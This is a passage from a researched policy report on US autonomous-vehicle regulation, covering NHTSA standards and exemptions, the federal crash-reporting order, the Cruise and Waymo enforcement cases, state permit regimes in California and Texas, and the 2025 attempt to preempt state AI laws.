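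Ann Carlson, a former acting head of NHTSA, drew the opposite lesson from Zoox. She told Ars Technica that the agency had made clear it expected developers of driverless vehicles to seek exemptions, and she called Tesla's refusal to do so "gobsmacking" (Bode, 2026, *Musk's Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards*). But Zoox had also certified its own vehicle first, and the investigation into it ended in an exemption, so Tesla might reasonably expect a similar outcome.

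The cap alone does not explain Tesla's choice, since an exemption could have covered 1,000 cars. But getting an exemption would have taken time, and 2,500 cars a year is a small number for a company that builds cars in volume. NHTSA could find that the Cybercab does not comply and require a recall, and a software update could not fix the problem because the car lacks a pedal. Or the agency could finish changing the brake standard first. Tesla could then build new Cybercabs legally, but the status of the early ones would remain in dispute. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) describes the two sides as sharing a goal but possibly disagreeing about the pace.

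### Rewriting the standards

NHTSA proposed the brake change on June 25, 2026. It would drop the pedal requirement for vehicles built only for automated driving but keep the strict limits on stopping distance, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD, insansız otonom araçlar için fren pedalı zorunluluğunu kaldırıyor*. In Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), Morrison described the approach as keeping the performance requirements while removing the parts that restrict design. The pedal is a good example, because regulators wanted cars to stop quickly and specified a foot control only because every car then had a human driver.

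By the end of July the agency had also proposed changes to its standards on transmission shifting, defrosting, wipers and tire labels, and had announced plans to revise those on controls, lighting, mirrors, stability control, sun visors and warning labels. Once this work is complete, exemptions "may no longer be necessary", according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. The proposed and planned changes cover every standard in Zoox's petition except the one on window glass, for which Zoox might still need an exemption. Until NHTSA finishes a rule, the existing standard stays in force, and the agency's case against Tesla is based entirely on this.

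Besides removing obstacles, NHTSA has begun work on rules for how the software must drive, which would be the first federal standard of that kind. Morrison told Bloomberg in July that the agency would ask the public to help identify "behavioral competencies" for self-driving vehicles and tests to measure them, and that officials aimed to finish before President Trump's term ends. Waymo's record shows why the agency might want such rules. The company had suspended freeway service after its cars drove through construction zones at speed, and its cars had repeatedly failed to stop or slow for school buses. Morrison had also told the industry to keep its cars out of the way of emergency crews.

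The schedule looks optimistic. On July 30 NHTSA announced a $5 million consortium with an affiliate of SAE to gather data for these standards over three years. That work would end in mid-2029, months after the president's term ends in January. NHTSA could write a first rule from partial results, but the rule would have to meet the 1966 Act's requirement for objective terms, which Sidley expected to cause trouble for the SELF DRIVE Act too. It is much harder to test objectively whether a car behaved sensibly around a fire engine than to test its braking distance.

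In the meantime, NHTSA is updating its guidance for developers for the first time since 2017, on subjects that include emergency responders, remote assistance and what a vehicle does after a crash. The guidance is not binding, and neither is the national strategy that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy released on September 3, the day the Cybercab entered service. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* promises federal standards for driving competence, clearer rules, wider commercial use for passengers and freight, and corridors that cross state lines. It also accuses the Biden administration of years of inaction but does not mention AV STEP.

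### What NHTSA cannot do alone

Only Congress can raise the 2,500 cap, because it is in the statute, but NHTSA can make the cap matter much less by changing the standards. If the agency finishes that work, the industry will have achieved one of its two main aims from 2017 without new legislation.

It cannot get protection from state rules nearly as easily. Each new standard on driving would displace differing state standards on the same subject, and the agency says its work will replace the patchwork of state rules with a single national standard. But this would happen one subject at a time, not all at once as under the 2017 bills. A standard on stopping for school buses would also leave open whether a state could require a permit before the car went into service.

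An exemption from NHTSA does not settle that either, because Section 30113 has no provision that stops states from enforcing conflicting laws on exempted cars. By contrast, in the same issue of the Federal Register that carried Zoox's petition, the agency that regulates truck drivers renewed exemptions for 12 drivers who did not meet its hearing standard and announced that no state could enforce a conflicting law against them. A car company could argue in court that a particular state rule conflicts with its exemption. But after the 2025 demonstration exemption, Nevada's transportation authority pointed out that Zoox still needed the state's approval to charge for rides.

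NHTSA has even less influence over lawsuits. It cannot ban arbitration clauses in customers' contracts or remove the savings clause from the 1966 Act. It could try to block some claims by writing standards like the one that protected Honda in *Geier*, but after *Williamson* it would have to explain in each standard why manufacturers should have a choice.

A later administration can try to undo whatever NHTSA does without Congress. Reversing a finished standard takes another round of public comment and a reasoned explanation, so companies could probably rely on the new brake rule for some years. Policy letters and guidance are easier to drop, and Zoox's exemption expires in July 2028 unless the agency renews it. A company deciding whether to build a factory for cars without pedals would want a longer commitment.

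## The federal crash-reporting order

NHTSA may need years to write a standard for how well software drives, but it can demand information from a company almost immediately. On June 29, 2021, thirteen days after a Senate committee rejected Thune's last self-driving proposal, the agency ordered about a hundred companies to report crashes involving driving automation. This Standing General Order is the only national rule that requires such reports. The agency has amended it three times, and under President Trump has loosened it but kept it in place.

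### The power behind the order

The 1966 Act lets NHTSA "require, by general or special order, any person to file reports". NHTSA used this power in *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) to impose a continuing duty to report future crashes. The agency reasoned that it could not judge whether a system had a safety defect without timely reports of its crashes, and that the Act did not require it to wait for injuries first. It treated driving software as "motor vehicle equipment", so the order also covered developers that don't build cars.

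The order also covers Level 2 systems, which a human must supervise. Trusting such a system too much is misuse, but foreseeable misuse can support a finding of defect under a 1975 court decision about pickup trucks that NHTSA cited.

Because the order demanded information and set no requirements for vehicles, the agency could skip the public comment period that a safety standard needs. The order did need approval from the White House budget office, which reviews federal paperwork. NHTSA (2021) applied on the day it issued the order and received a six-month approval the next day. Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021) puts the number of companies covered by the order at 108, including carmakers, robotics firms, ride-hailing services and software developers. The order does not require car owners to report.

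A crash counts if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. This prevents companies from leaving out a crash because the system returned control to the driver a moment earlier. Companies must also report crashes alleged in sources such as lawsuits or news stories before they have checked the claims. In 2021 they had one day to report a serious crash. A late, incomplete or untruthful report could bring a fine of up to $22,992 per violation per day, capped at about $115 million for a related series of violations, and NHTSA could refer the case to the Justice Department.

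### From one day to five

NHTSA first amended the order in August 2021, without changing its substance. The second amendment, which took effect in May 2023, added a five-day deadline for some less serious crashes and revised the definition of when a system is "engaged", according to Walters and Watkins's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (2023). NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) made the largest changes. The agency's chief counsel signed it on April 24, 2025, and it took effect that June.

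| | 2021 order | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for a serious crash | One day | Five days |
| Serious crash, Level 2 | Death, hospital treatment, airbag, tow-away, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar person involved | Death, trip to hospital, airbag, or a vehicle striking such a person |
| Serious crash, self-driving | Same as Level 2 | Same as Level 2, plus tow-away |
| Other self-driving crashes | All, monthly | Monthly, if damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the self-driving vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle |
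| Company with no crashes | Monthly report anyway | No report |
| Maximum penalty per violation per day | $22,992 | $27,874 |

Some of the reports that are no longer required gave NHTSA little information. A carmaker and its software supplier no longer both have to report the same crash unless they know different things about it. The $1,000 threshold mainly excludes cases in which another driver bumped a stationary self-driving car. Other changes deprive the agency of useful information. If a Level 2 car hits a barrier and has to be towed, the manufacturer need not report the crash as long as no airbag deployed and nobody went to the hospital. NHTSA may also learn of a death four days later than before.

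The agency kept the 30-second window, the duty to report unverified allegations and the coverage of Level 2 systems. It also renewed the order for three years, until April 2028.

In 2026 NHTSA asked the public whether to change the order. Its May notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), reports fourteen comments, four of them from one person. Most were supportive. One commenter wanted Level 2 removed, but the agency refused because Level 2 reports had informed "numerous" investigations. It also declined requests to collect mileage and near-misses, and left the order as it was. The agency estimates that the 106 companies then on the list, and any that join them, will spend about 19,200 hours a year on reports, down from 31,300 under the previous version.

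### What companies have reported

The first data release, in 2022, covered about nine months, and WHDH's *NHTSA releases Tesla Autopilot data as scrutiny mounts* gives the counts by company. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) and *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation* (Espeland, 2026) are analyses of later data by NHTSA staff. Both remove duplicates and sort the self-driving crashes by type and by what the vehicle was doing beforehand. The most detailed tally of Tesla's crashes in the November 2026 release comes from Motorhead (2026), a newsletter critical of the company, in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*.

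| What the count covers | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 crashes, all companies | First release, 2022 | 367, including 273 for Tesla |
| Self-driving crashes, all companies | First release, 2022 | 130, including 62 for Waymo, 34 for the shuttle operator Transdev and 23 for Cruise |
| Self-driving crashes, without duplicates | July 2021 to June 2025 | 1,493 |
| Reports from Waymo and Zoox | Since 2021 | More than 2,700 |
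| Tesla robotaxi crashes | July 2025 to September 2026 | 43, including 24 with no safety monitor in the car |
| Tesla driver-assistance crashes in which an airbag went off | January to September 2026 | 950 |

The number of reports is growing quickly. NHTSA expects about 3,700 Level 2 reports and about 5,400 self-driving reports a year. The self-driving figure is more than three times the number of separate self-driving crashes its staff counted over four years.

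### Why the counts cannot rank companies

A company may report more crashes only because its vehicles drove more miles. The order does not require companies to report mileage or the number of vehicles, and when NHTSA published the first data, it warned that nobody could use them to compare manufacturers' safety. In 2026, NHTSA described the order as an early warning of defects and noted that the agency can demand mileage once it opens an investigation.

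Companies also differ in how many of their crashes they know about. Some cars send data to the manufacturer within moments of an impact. Others send nothing, and the manufacturer finds out only if the owner complains. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* acknowledges that a company with better data may report more crashes. Tesla's cars are unusually well connected, which probably explains part of its 273 reported Level 2 crashes in 2022, though nobody can tell how much.

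Self-driving companies have the opposite problem because they usually know about every scrape. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research group, tried to use these reports to compare driverless cars with human drivers. In its comment to the agency, IIHS (2026) explains that it first discarded a quarter of the separate incidents because they happened off public roads, involved a person driving, or were not crashes. It then set aside 78% of the rest as milder than anything people normally report to the police. About one incident in six was left, and from these IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* draws the conclusion in its title. The raw counts would have made Waymo look like one of the worst drivers in the country.

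The same caution applies to Motorhead's headline. Tesla's driverless taxis covered nearly two million miles through September, so their 24 crashes amount to about one every 80,000 miles. How bad that rate is depends on how many of the 24 a human driver would have reported.

Companies may ask NHTSA to withhold three items: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. IIHS complained that some companies withhold the entire account. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, had the same problem with the redacted records on Tesla's fatal crashes.

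The written account can be the most important part of a crash report. Motorhead found five Tesla robotaxi crashes in which, according to the written accounts, a remote human operator was driving. Tesla recorded its automated system as engaged in all five, and in two it left the remote operator out of the field meant for that information. A researcher using only the form's other fields would have blamed the software for crashes that happened while a person was driving.

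The carmakers' association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, argues that crash data without mileage cannot support sound policy, and that producing the data is a heavy burden on companies. The first point is correct, but the association's own members have the missing mileage figures.

### What Cruise left out

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but struck her too. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

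Cruise employees knew by the next morning that the car had dragged the pedestrian. The company filed its one-day report to NHTSA that day, describing the collision but not the dragging. Its follow-up report ten days later also left out the dragging. NHTSA opened a defect investigation that month, and in November Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how the software behaved after a crash.

In September 2024, Cruise agreed in a consent order with NHTSA to pay $1.5 million for its incomplete reports. It also had to submit a compliance plan and give the agency more detail about its operations for at least two years. That November, it admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Federal prosecutors deferred the charge on condition that it cooperate and improve its compliance.

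Two million dollars was a small sum for a subsidiary of General Motors, and losing its California permits hurt Cruise far more. The criminal admission was a stronger warning to other companies than the money. The order legally required Cruise to describe the crash fully within days, although it did not uncover the dragging, which the car's own video showed. Without that requirement, NHTSA would have had to ask the right question before it could punish a misleading answer.

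### Investigations that began with reports

Avride, a developer that was testing self-driving cars in Texas, is a more ordinary example. NHTSA opened an investigation of the company's software on May 6, 2026, and the opening document, *ODI Resume* (2026), gives crash reports under the order as the reason. There had been 16 crashes, with one minor injury. The cars were changing lanes into other vehicles and failing to avoid objects in the road, although each had a safety monitor in the driver's seat.

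Avride replied that its incidents were declining relative to its mileage, a claim outsiders could not check from the reports. In August it recalled 223 vehicles to update their software, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. The agency obtained this remedy three and a half months after opening its case, and nobody had been seriously hurt.

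Four crash reports also led NHTSA to begin a much larger investigation in October 2024, covering Tesla's Full Self-Driving software in about 2.4 million cars. The reported crashes happened in sun glare, fog or dust, and one killed a pedestrian.

The order also covers small companies. It names comma.ai, whose openpilot software owners install in ordinary cars for driver assistance. In September 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation of openpilot after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people and injured eleven, according to *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026). NHTSA also looks for crashes in police reports, news stories and owners' complaints, partly to check whether companies are reporting what they should.

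### Quick to issue, easy to withdraw

The Center for Auto Safety (2021), which later criticized the House bills, called the order "an excellent initial approach" within weeks of its release. NHTSA had acted while Congress was stuck, and it could adjust the details as it learned which reports were useful. Companies had to comply regardless of state requirements, and the agency could get its data without settling the argument over preemption.

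But the order requires reports only after a crash, so, like the database in Latta's bill, it doesn't cover a robotaxi that blocks a fire engine without hitting anything. The order also sets no minimum for how well the software must drive, so even a company with a terrible safety record complies if it reports every crash on time.

A new administration could also withdraw the order as quickly as NHTSA issued it. In December 2024, Reuters reported that Trump's transition team had recommended scrapping the requirement, which Tesla disliked. The administration loosened it instead, but could have withdrawn it without a vote in Congress. The order also depends on approval from the White House budget office, because nobody has to answer a federal request for information that lacks it. The last three-year approval dated from March 2023 and seems to have lapsed before NHTSA asked for its reinstatement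 in May 2026, though companies kept reporting.

A regulation would be harder to undo than the order. Honigman's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements* reported that the agency would propose one, though it gives the order's old expiry date of April 2026. In May 2026, NHTSA still planned to propose the rule but had not done so. The House highway bill would write the reporting requirements into statute.

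NHTSA could do all this under powers Congress gave it long before self-driving cars existed. It could require companies to report, and it could order a recall if the reports pointed to a defect. The threat of a recall gives a company like Avride a reason to fix its software soon after an investigation opens. Incident reporting by frontier AI developers, by contrast, required new state statutes.

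## State permits

A state can keep a self-driving car off its roads before anything goes wrong, which NHTSA usually cannot do. With no national law, states that wanted control before launch wrote their own rules. Some, such as California and Texas, require permits, while New York requires a licensed driver in every self-driving car.

### How many states have rules

IIHS's *Highly automated vehicles* (2026) sorts states by the kind of operation their rules cover. As of July 2026, 28 states had rules for deployment, meaning regular use and not just tests. The rules in three of those states are limited in scope. Virginia's, for example, apply to a pilot program for the trucks that shield road crews. Another eight states and the District of Columbia had rules only for testing, and 14 states had no specific rules. The Congressional Research Service's count of 43 states includes any legislation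 on automated vehicles, so it does not show where a company can run a service.

Other counts differ slightly. The map in MultiState's *States Ramp Up Autonomous Vehicle Laws as Deployment Expands* shows 26 states allowing full deployment in April 2026. IIHS lists Connecticut, Illinois and Minnesota as having no rules, but Tenley Smith found testing rules in all three, two of them set by governors' orders. A state without specific rules may still allow self-driving cars under its ordinary traffic code.

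In 2025, legislators in 25 states introduced 67 bills on self-driving cars, and Arizona, Louisiana, Montana, Nevada and the District of Columbia enacted new laws, according to Route Fifty's *With more self-driving cars on the road, states put more rules* (2025).

### California's two agencies

California's legislature allowed testing in 2012, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) began allowing cars without a driver in April 2018. A robotaxi company also needs approval from the California Public Utilities Commission, which reviews its passenger safety plan. CBS News reported in November 2025 that the DMV had approved a larger area for Waymo, but the commission had yet to approve service in San Diego. The commission approved Waymo's safety plan for a larger area and a new vehicle in August 2026, in its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). If both approvals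 concern the same expansion, they came about nine months apart, though Waymo may have spent some of that time preparing its plan.

On April 28, 2026, the DMV finished its largest revision of the rules since 2018, and it describes the main changes in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company must now log 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to run a commercial car service. It must also prepare a safety case. The law firm Covington notes in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) that the Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements did not change.

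The DMV will also collect information that NHTSA's crash-reporting order leaves out. Companies must report their mileage and every time a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and needs a person to move it. They must keep sending crash reports to the state in the federal format even if NHTSA withdraws its order, according to the California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a June hearing.

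### Texas asks for a written statement

Texas's old law barred both cities and state agencies from regulating self-driving vehicles, according to a bill analysis for the Texas Legislature. In 2025 the Legislature passed *S.B. No. 2807*, which requires anyone carrying goods or passengers commercially without a human driver to get authorization from the Texas DMV. The department began enforcing this requirement on May 28, 2026, and opened a public complaint process, according to its *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026).

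In Texas, an applicant must state in writing that its self-driving vehicles are registered and insured and can obey traffic law, meet federal standards, record data, and stop safely if the system fails. It must also give the Department of Public Safety a plan for emergency crews. If the paperwork is complete, the DMV must approve the application. The authorization is free and never expires, according to Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. Robotaxi companies must also follow the state's ride-hailing rules.

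| | California | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Proof before launch | Test miles and a safety case | A written statement |
| Minimum insurance | $5 million | Same as for ordinary vehicles |
| Traffic violations | Police send the manufacturer a notice with no set penalty | Police ticket the owner or the authorized company |
| When the state can restrict a service | When public safety requires it | When serious injury has happened or is likely, and the company has failed to fix the problem |
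| Local powers | Emergency officials can order cars out of an area | Cities may not regulate the cars |

Texas is stricter than California about traffic tickets. Oddly, though, its DMV can suspend a company immediately for failing to update its paperwork but not for operating dangerous cars. In that case, the department must first send a notice with its evidence and allow a reasonable time for repairs. A company that fails to act can ask for a review before the penalty takes effect and a hearing afterwards. If the state does not hold the hearing within 60 days, the company automatically gets its authorization back.

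### The states that held out

New York allows only testing, with a licensed driver in the car and $5 million of insurance per vehicle. Massachusetts also requires a driver. Companies have backed bills to open more of these markets, but by May 2026 the bills had stalled in at least eight states, including New York, Virginia, Oregon and Maryland. Bloomberg Government's *Push for Driverless Car Legalization Stalls in States Nationwide* (2026) attributes the stalls to opposition from groups tied to the Teamsters and the AFL-CIO, which argued that the bills threatened jobs, road safety and local control.

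In 2023, union leaders objected to leaving the issue to state legislatures. By 2026 they were winning in those legislatures, and a federal law that displaced state rules could undo their victories.

Washington, D.C., also requires a driver, but a bill from Councilmember Charles Allen may offer a compromise. It would create permits for driverless service and tax the cars by the mile. The money would go to a labor support fund and the regional transit system, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*. Industry witnesses at a July 2026 hearing generally supported the bill but objected to the tax and to limits on the number of vehicles. Allen does not mind that the city is acting later than other places, because it can learn from them.

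### How Cruise lost its permits

In August 2023 California's Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise to expand its commercial service to all hours. Within days, Cruise cars froze at intersections, blocked emergency responders and collided with a fire truck. At the time, the DMV could formally penalize a company only by suspending or revoking its permit. It instead got Cruise to agree to halve its fleet.

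Later that October, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, the DMV suspended the company's permits for commercial service and for testing without a driver. The state was responding both to the crash and to claims that Cruise had paused the video before the part that showed the dragging. Cruise could still test with a human at the wheel, but it never regained permission to run cars without one.

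California acted within weeks, while NHTSA took until September 2024 to reach a settlement over Cruise's incomplete crash reports. The state could move faster because Cruise needed its permission to operate.

The two governments had also responded differently to a crash in 2021, when a test car from the developer Pony.ai hit a road divider and a traffic sign. The California DMV quickly took away the company's permit. NHTSA concluded that the three recalled cars could go back on the road once the faulty code was corrected.

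### Emergency scenes in San Francisco

Many of San Francisco's complaints about robotaxis concern cars that stop in the wrong place. The state, not the city, decides whether robotaxi companies can offer commercial service, so in January 2023 the county transportation authority asked the Public Utilities Commission to reject Waymo's request to operate citywide. The authority cited 911 calls about cars that had blocked traffic for anywhere from minutes to hours.

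California's legislature addressed some of these complaints in a 2024 law, but the dispute intensified after a blackout on December 20, 2025. With the traffic signals out, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Mayor Daniel Lurie contacted Waymo's chief executive himself. The company later updated its software for blackouts.

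Since July 1, 2026, companies have had to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. The DMV's new rules also let local emergency officials close an area to driverless cars, and companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes. A company that fails to comply can face limits on its permit.

The rules on traffic violations look weaker. An officer who sees a driverless car break the law can leave a notice in the car, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to forward it to the DMV, or 24 if the officer reports a danger of injury. The police do not have to send the DMV a copy, so the state relies on companies to report the notices they receive. According to the Assembly's paper, it is also unclear what the DMV would do with the notices.

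In late July Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, introduced a bill in Congress that would make NHTSA set minimum standards for how self-driving vehicles deal with emergency crews.

### The freeway order

On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo from running driverless cars on California freeways. The agency called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones where people were working, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). The order covers Waymo's permits for both commercial service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways,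 Including LA* (2026).

In May, similar incidents had led Waymo to pause freeway rides nationwide and the DMV to impose restrictions. Waymo recalled its cars in June to correct the problem and began restoring the rides in late July. The November incidents showed that the recall's software update had not solved the problem.

Waymo replied that the latest incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. It again stopped driverless freeway rides in every market, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, although the order applied only in California. The company said it wanted to "evaluate our performance" (Paoletto 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Its cars kept running on city streets, and it continued to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. The DMV will lift the restriction when Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem.

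Under the old rules, California's DMV would have had to either suspend Waymo's permit or ask for voluntary limits, as it did with Cruise. The April rules let it restrict a company by road type, so it could take the cars off the roads where they were failing without suspending the rest of the service. This would have been harder in Texas. The DMV there would have had to decide that serious injury was likely, which is plausible when cars drive into work zones, and then give Waymo time to correct the problem.

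### Driverless trucks in California

Until April 2026, California did not allow self-driving vehicles over 10,000 pounds, so some of its truck developers tested in Texas and other states, according to Carrier Atlas, a trade site. The new rules allow heavy trucks, but a developer must first drive 500,000 test miles with a human aboard and then another 500,000 without one. At least 100,000 miles at each stage must be in California.

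Teamsters California, the union's state organization, sued in August to overturn the truck rules. The Teamsters (2026) argue that the DMV avoided a required economic study by using a process meant for changes with less than $50 million in costs or benefits in the first year. They also object to the agency's estimate that driverless trucks would eliminate no jobs. In the complaint, quoted by Missoula Current, they warn that the trucks could eventually replace more than 200,000 drivers in the state.

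Both job estimates could be right, because they cover different periods. A developer that must complete a million test miles is unlikely to replace many drivers in the first year. The union has a stronger argument about spending. It expects truck companies to invest hundreds of millions of dollars to enter the California market, and spending even part of that in the first year could exceed the limit. The state did not wait for the court, and gave Aurora and Kodiak the first testing permits days after the suit (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*).

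### Waymo's growth and safety record

Supporters of a federal law say differing state rules hold the technology back. In July 2026 Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked Congress for a voluntary federal program with power to override states, "to avoid a patchwork of State laws", according to Holland & Knight (2026).

Waymo has grown quickly under these rules. It served five cities in November 2025 and 15 metropolitan areas a year later, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The company says it now gives more than half a million rides a week, or over two million a month. That figure is plausible, because the Assembly's paper puts Waymo's California service alone at more than a million trips a month in September 2025.

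The patchwork of state rules matters more if Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers, because people in states that keep them out may suffer injuries that the cars would have prevented. Over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than it estimates human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). The company puts the difference at 841 injury crashes, as quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). That implies its cars had about 185 injury crashes, and human drivers would have had about 1,025.

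IIHS, which is independent of Waymo, found a smaller but still large advantage. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). IIHS also counted crashes without injuries, so the two percentages measure different things. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) reports that Austin was an exception.

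Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so its older miles may be of little use in judging its current cars. The figures also don't count cars that drive into a closed work zone without hitting anyone. Waymo's cars can therefore crash less, as the company claims, and still have been dangerous on freeways, as the DMV claims.

### What the patchwork costs

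A robotaxi works in one metropolitan area, so its operator can start in states with convenient rules and leave the others for later. The operator can use the same car in each state because federal standards govern most of the equipment. The differences between states open to robotaxis mostly mean extra paperwork and insurance. Tenley Smith found that 19 states require only the coverage that ordinary cars need, and that no state's minimum exceeds $10 million. Even the industry's association wrote, in RealClearPolicy's *25 States Have Autonomous Vehicle Laws* (2024), that the state laws had enough in common to help avoid a patchwork of rules.

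California's strict permit rules have not kept companies out of the state. Since 2021, companies have reported 1,352 crashes in California, 435 in Arizona, 237 in Texas, and fewer than 100 in any other state. These counts roughly indicate where the cars operate. California probably attracts companies with advantages such as its large cities and the engineers who live there, and its permit requirements have not outweighed them.

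Companies lose more from being shut out of markets such as New York and Boston than from differences in state forms and insurance rules. Standardizing those rules would not open these cities to driverless service. A federal law would have to override the states' refusal to allow it, which is what opponents of the car bills resist most. Companies that complain about a patchwork of state laws usually want both standard rules and a federal override, but the evidence of harm is much stronger for the closed markets.

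Waymo might have grown faster under one national rule, and its parent company, Alphabet, can pay for lawyers and test miles that a startup cannot. Waymo's growth therefore does not prove that complying with different state rules is cheap for every company. The number of companies with California permits to test with a driver has fallen from a peak of 58 to 36. Some may have left because of the rules, but others probably ran out of money or merged.

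Regulators in one state can also affect service in others. When California restricted Waymo's freeway driving, riders in Phoenix and Austin lost their freeway trips too. Strict rules in one state therefore cost the company more than the paperwork there, but other states also get some of the benefit of California's supervision.

Trucking companies have less freedom to choose where they operate, because a single state that doesn't allow driverless trucks can block a route. The industry association's article cited routes from Arizona to Florida and from Texas to North Dakota. In IIHS's table, every state on the direct path allows driverless trucks, although Kansas requires a licensed driver aboard for the first year in some cases. Reaching the Northeast is harder because New York still requires a driver. A carmaker selling self-driving cars to families would have similar trouble, because its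 customers would expect to cross state lines.

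## State AI laws and the federal attempts to block them

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The consumer group Public Citizen counted at least 200 state laws on automation that the clause would have blocked, including rules for self-driving vehicles, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025). The clause might therefore have suspended state permit rules that federal self-driving car bills had failed to change since 2017.

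The clause was a *moratorium* that would have suspended state laws for a set number of years without replacing them with federal rules. The Senate removed it. The Trump administration has since pursued a similar result through an executive order, court filings and a threat to withhold money, while California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws for frontier AI developers.

### The 2025 moratorium

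Under the House text, states and cities could not enforce "any law or regulation" that regulated AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems", with a few exceptions. Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, found no precedent for such a broad ban without an accompanying federal policy. Congress had sometimes removed state rules without replacing them, as in the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978. But that act covered only airlines' "rates, routes, or services", and states continued to license pilots and zone the land around airports.

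The ban's wording was also hard to apply. It would have let states keep laws that "facilitate" AI but not laws that restrict it, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a report from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that opposed the ban. Texas's 2025 law on driverless taxis does both, since it authorizes the service and sets conditions on it. Private companies could have sued to enforce the ban, so a state might have spent years in court finding out which of its laws had survived.

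Business groups, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, wanted consistent rules across the country. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general opposed the moratorium, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* (2025). The moratorium divided Republicans, whereas any split in the votes on the car bills had mostly followed party lines.

The sponsors of a ban on state AI laws put it in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's tax and spending package. As a budget reconciliation bill, the package could pass the Senate without Democratic votes, but reconciliation is meant for taxes and spending, not for banning state laws. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on whether provisions fit the rules, raised concerns about the ban.

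Ted Cruz, who was managing the provision, responded by tying it to broadband money. The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD) gives states $42.45 billion to extend internet service, and the bill would have added $500 million. Bullock describes the revised ban as a condition on states that accepted the new money. The Center for American Progress read it as still binding every state and putting the whole $42.45 billion at risk. Cruz's version also dropped a House exemption for criminal laws. Utah had recently extended its law on child sexual abuse material to cover AI-generated images, and the Senate text might have stopped the state from enforcing it.

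Cruz then made a deal with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican whose state had passed the first law protecting musicians from AI voice cloning. They cut the ban to five years and exempted state laws on child online safety and copyright, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The unfinished state AI regulation debate*. Blackburn soon abandoned the deal. She said the provision "could allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", and that Congress should pass its own laws on children's safety and privacy before it blocked state laws. Five Democratic senators had made much the same objection to the self-driving car bill in March 2018.

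On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip the moratorium from the bill. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because nearly all of the provision's supporters, who had been negotiating over it days before, must have voted to remove it. After Blackburn withdrew her support, it probably could not pass, and senators had nothing to gain by voting for it. The Center for American Progress blamed the drafting and the reconciliation rules, although it had every reason to present the vote as a rejection of preemption. Cruz promised to try again.

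### The defense bill

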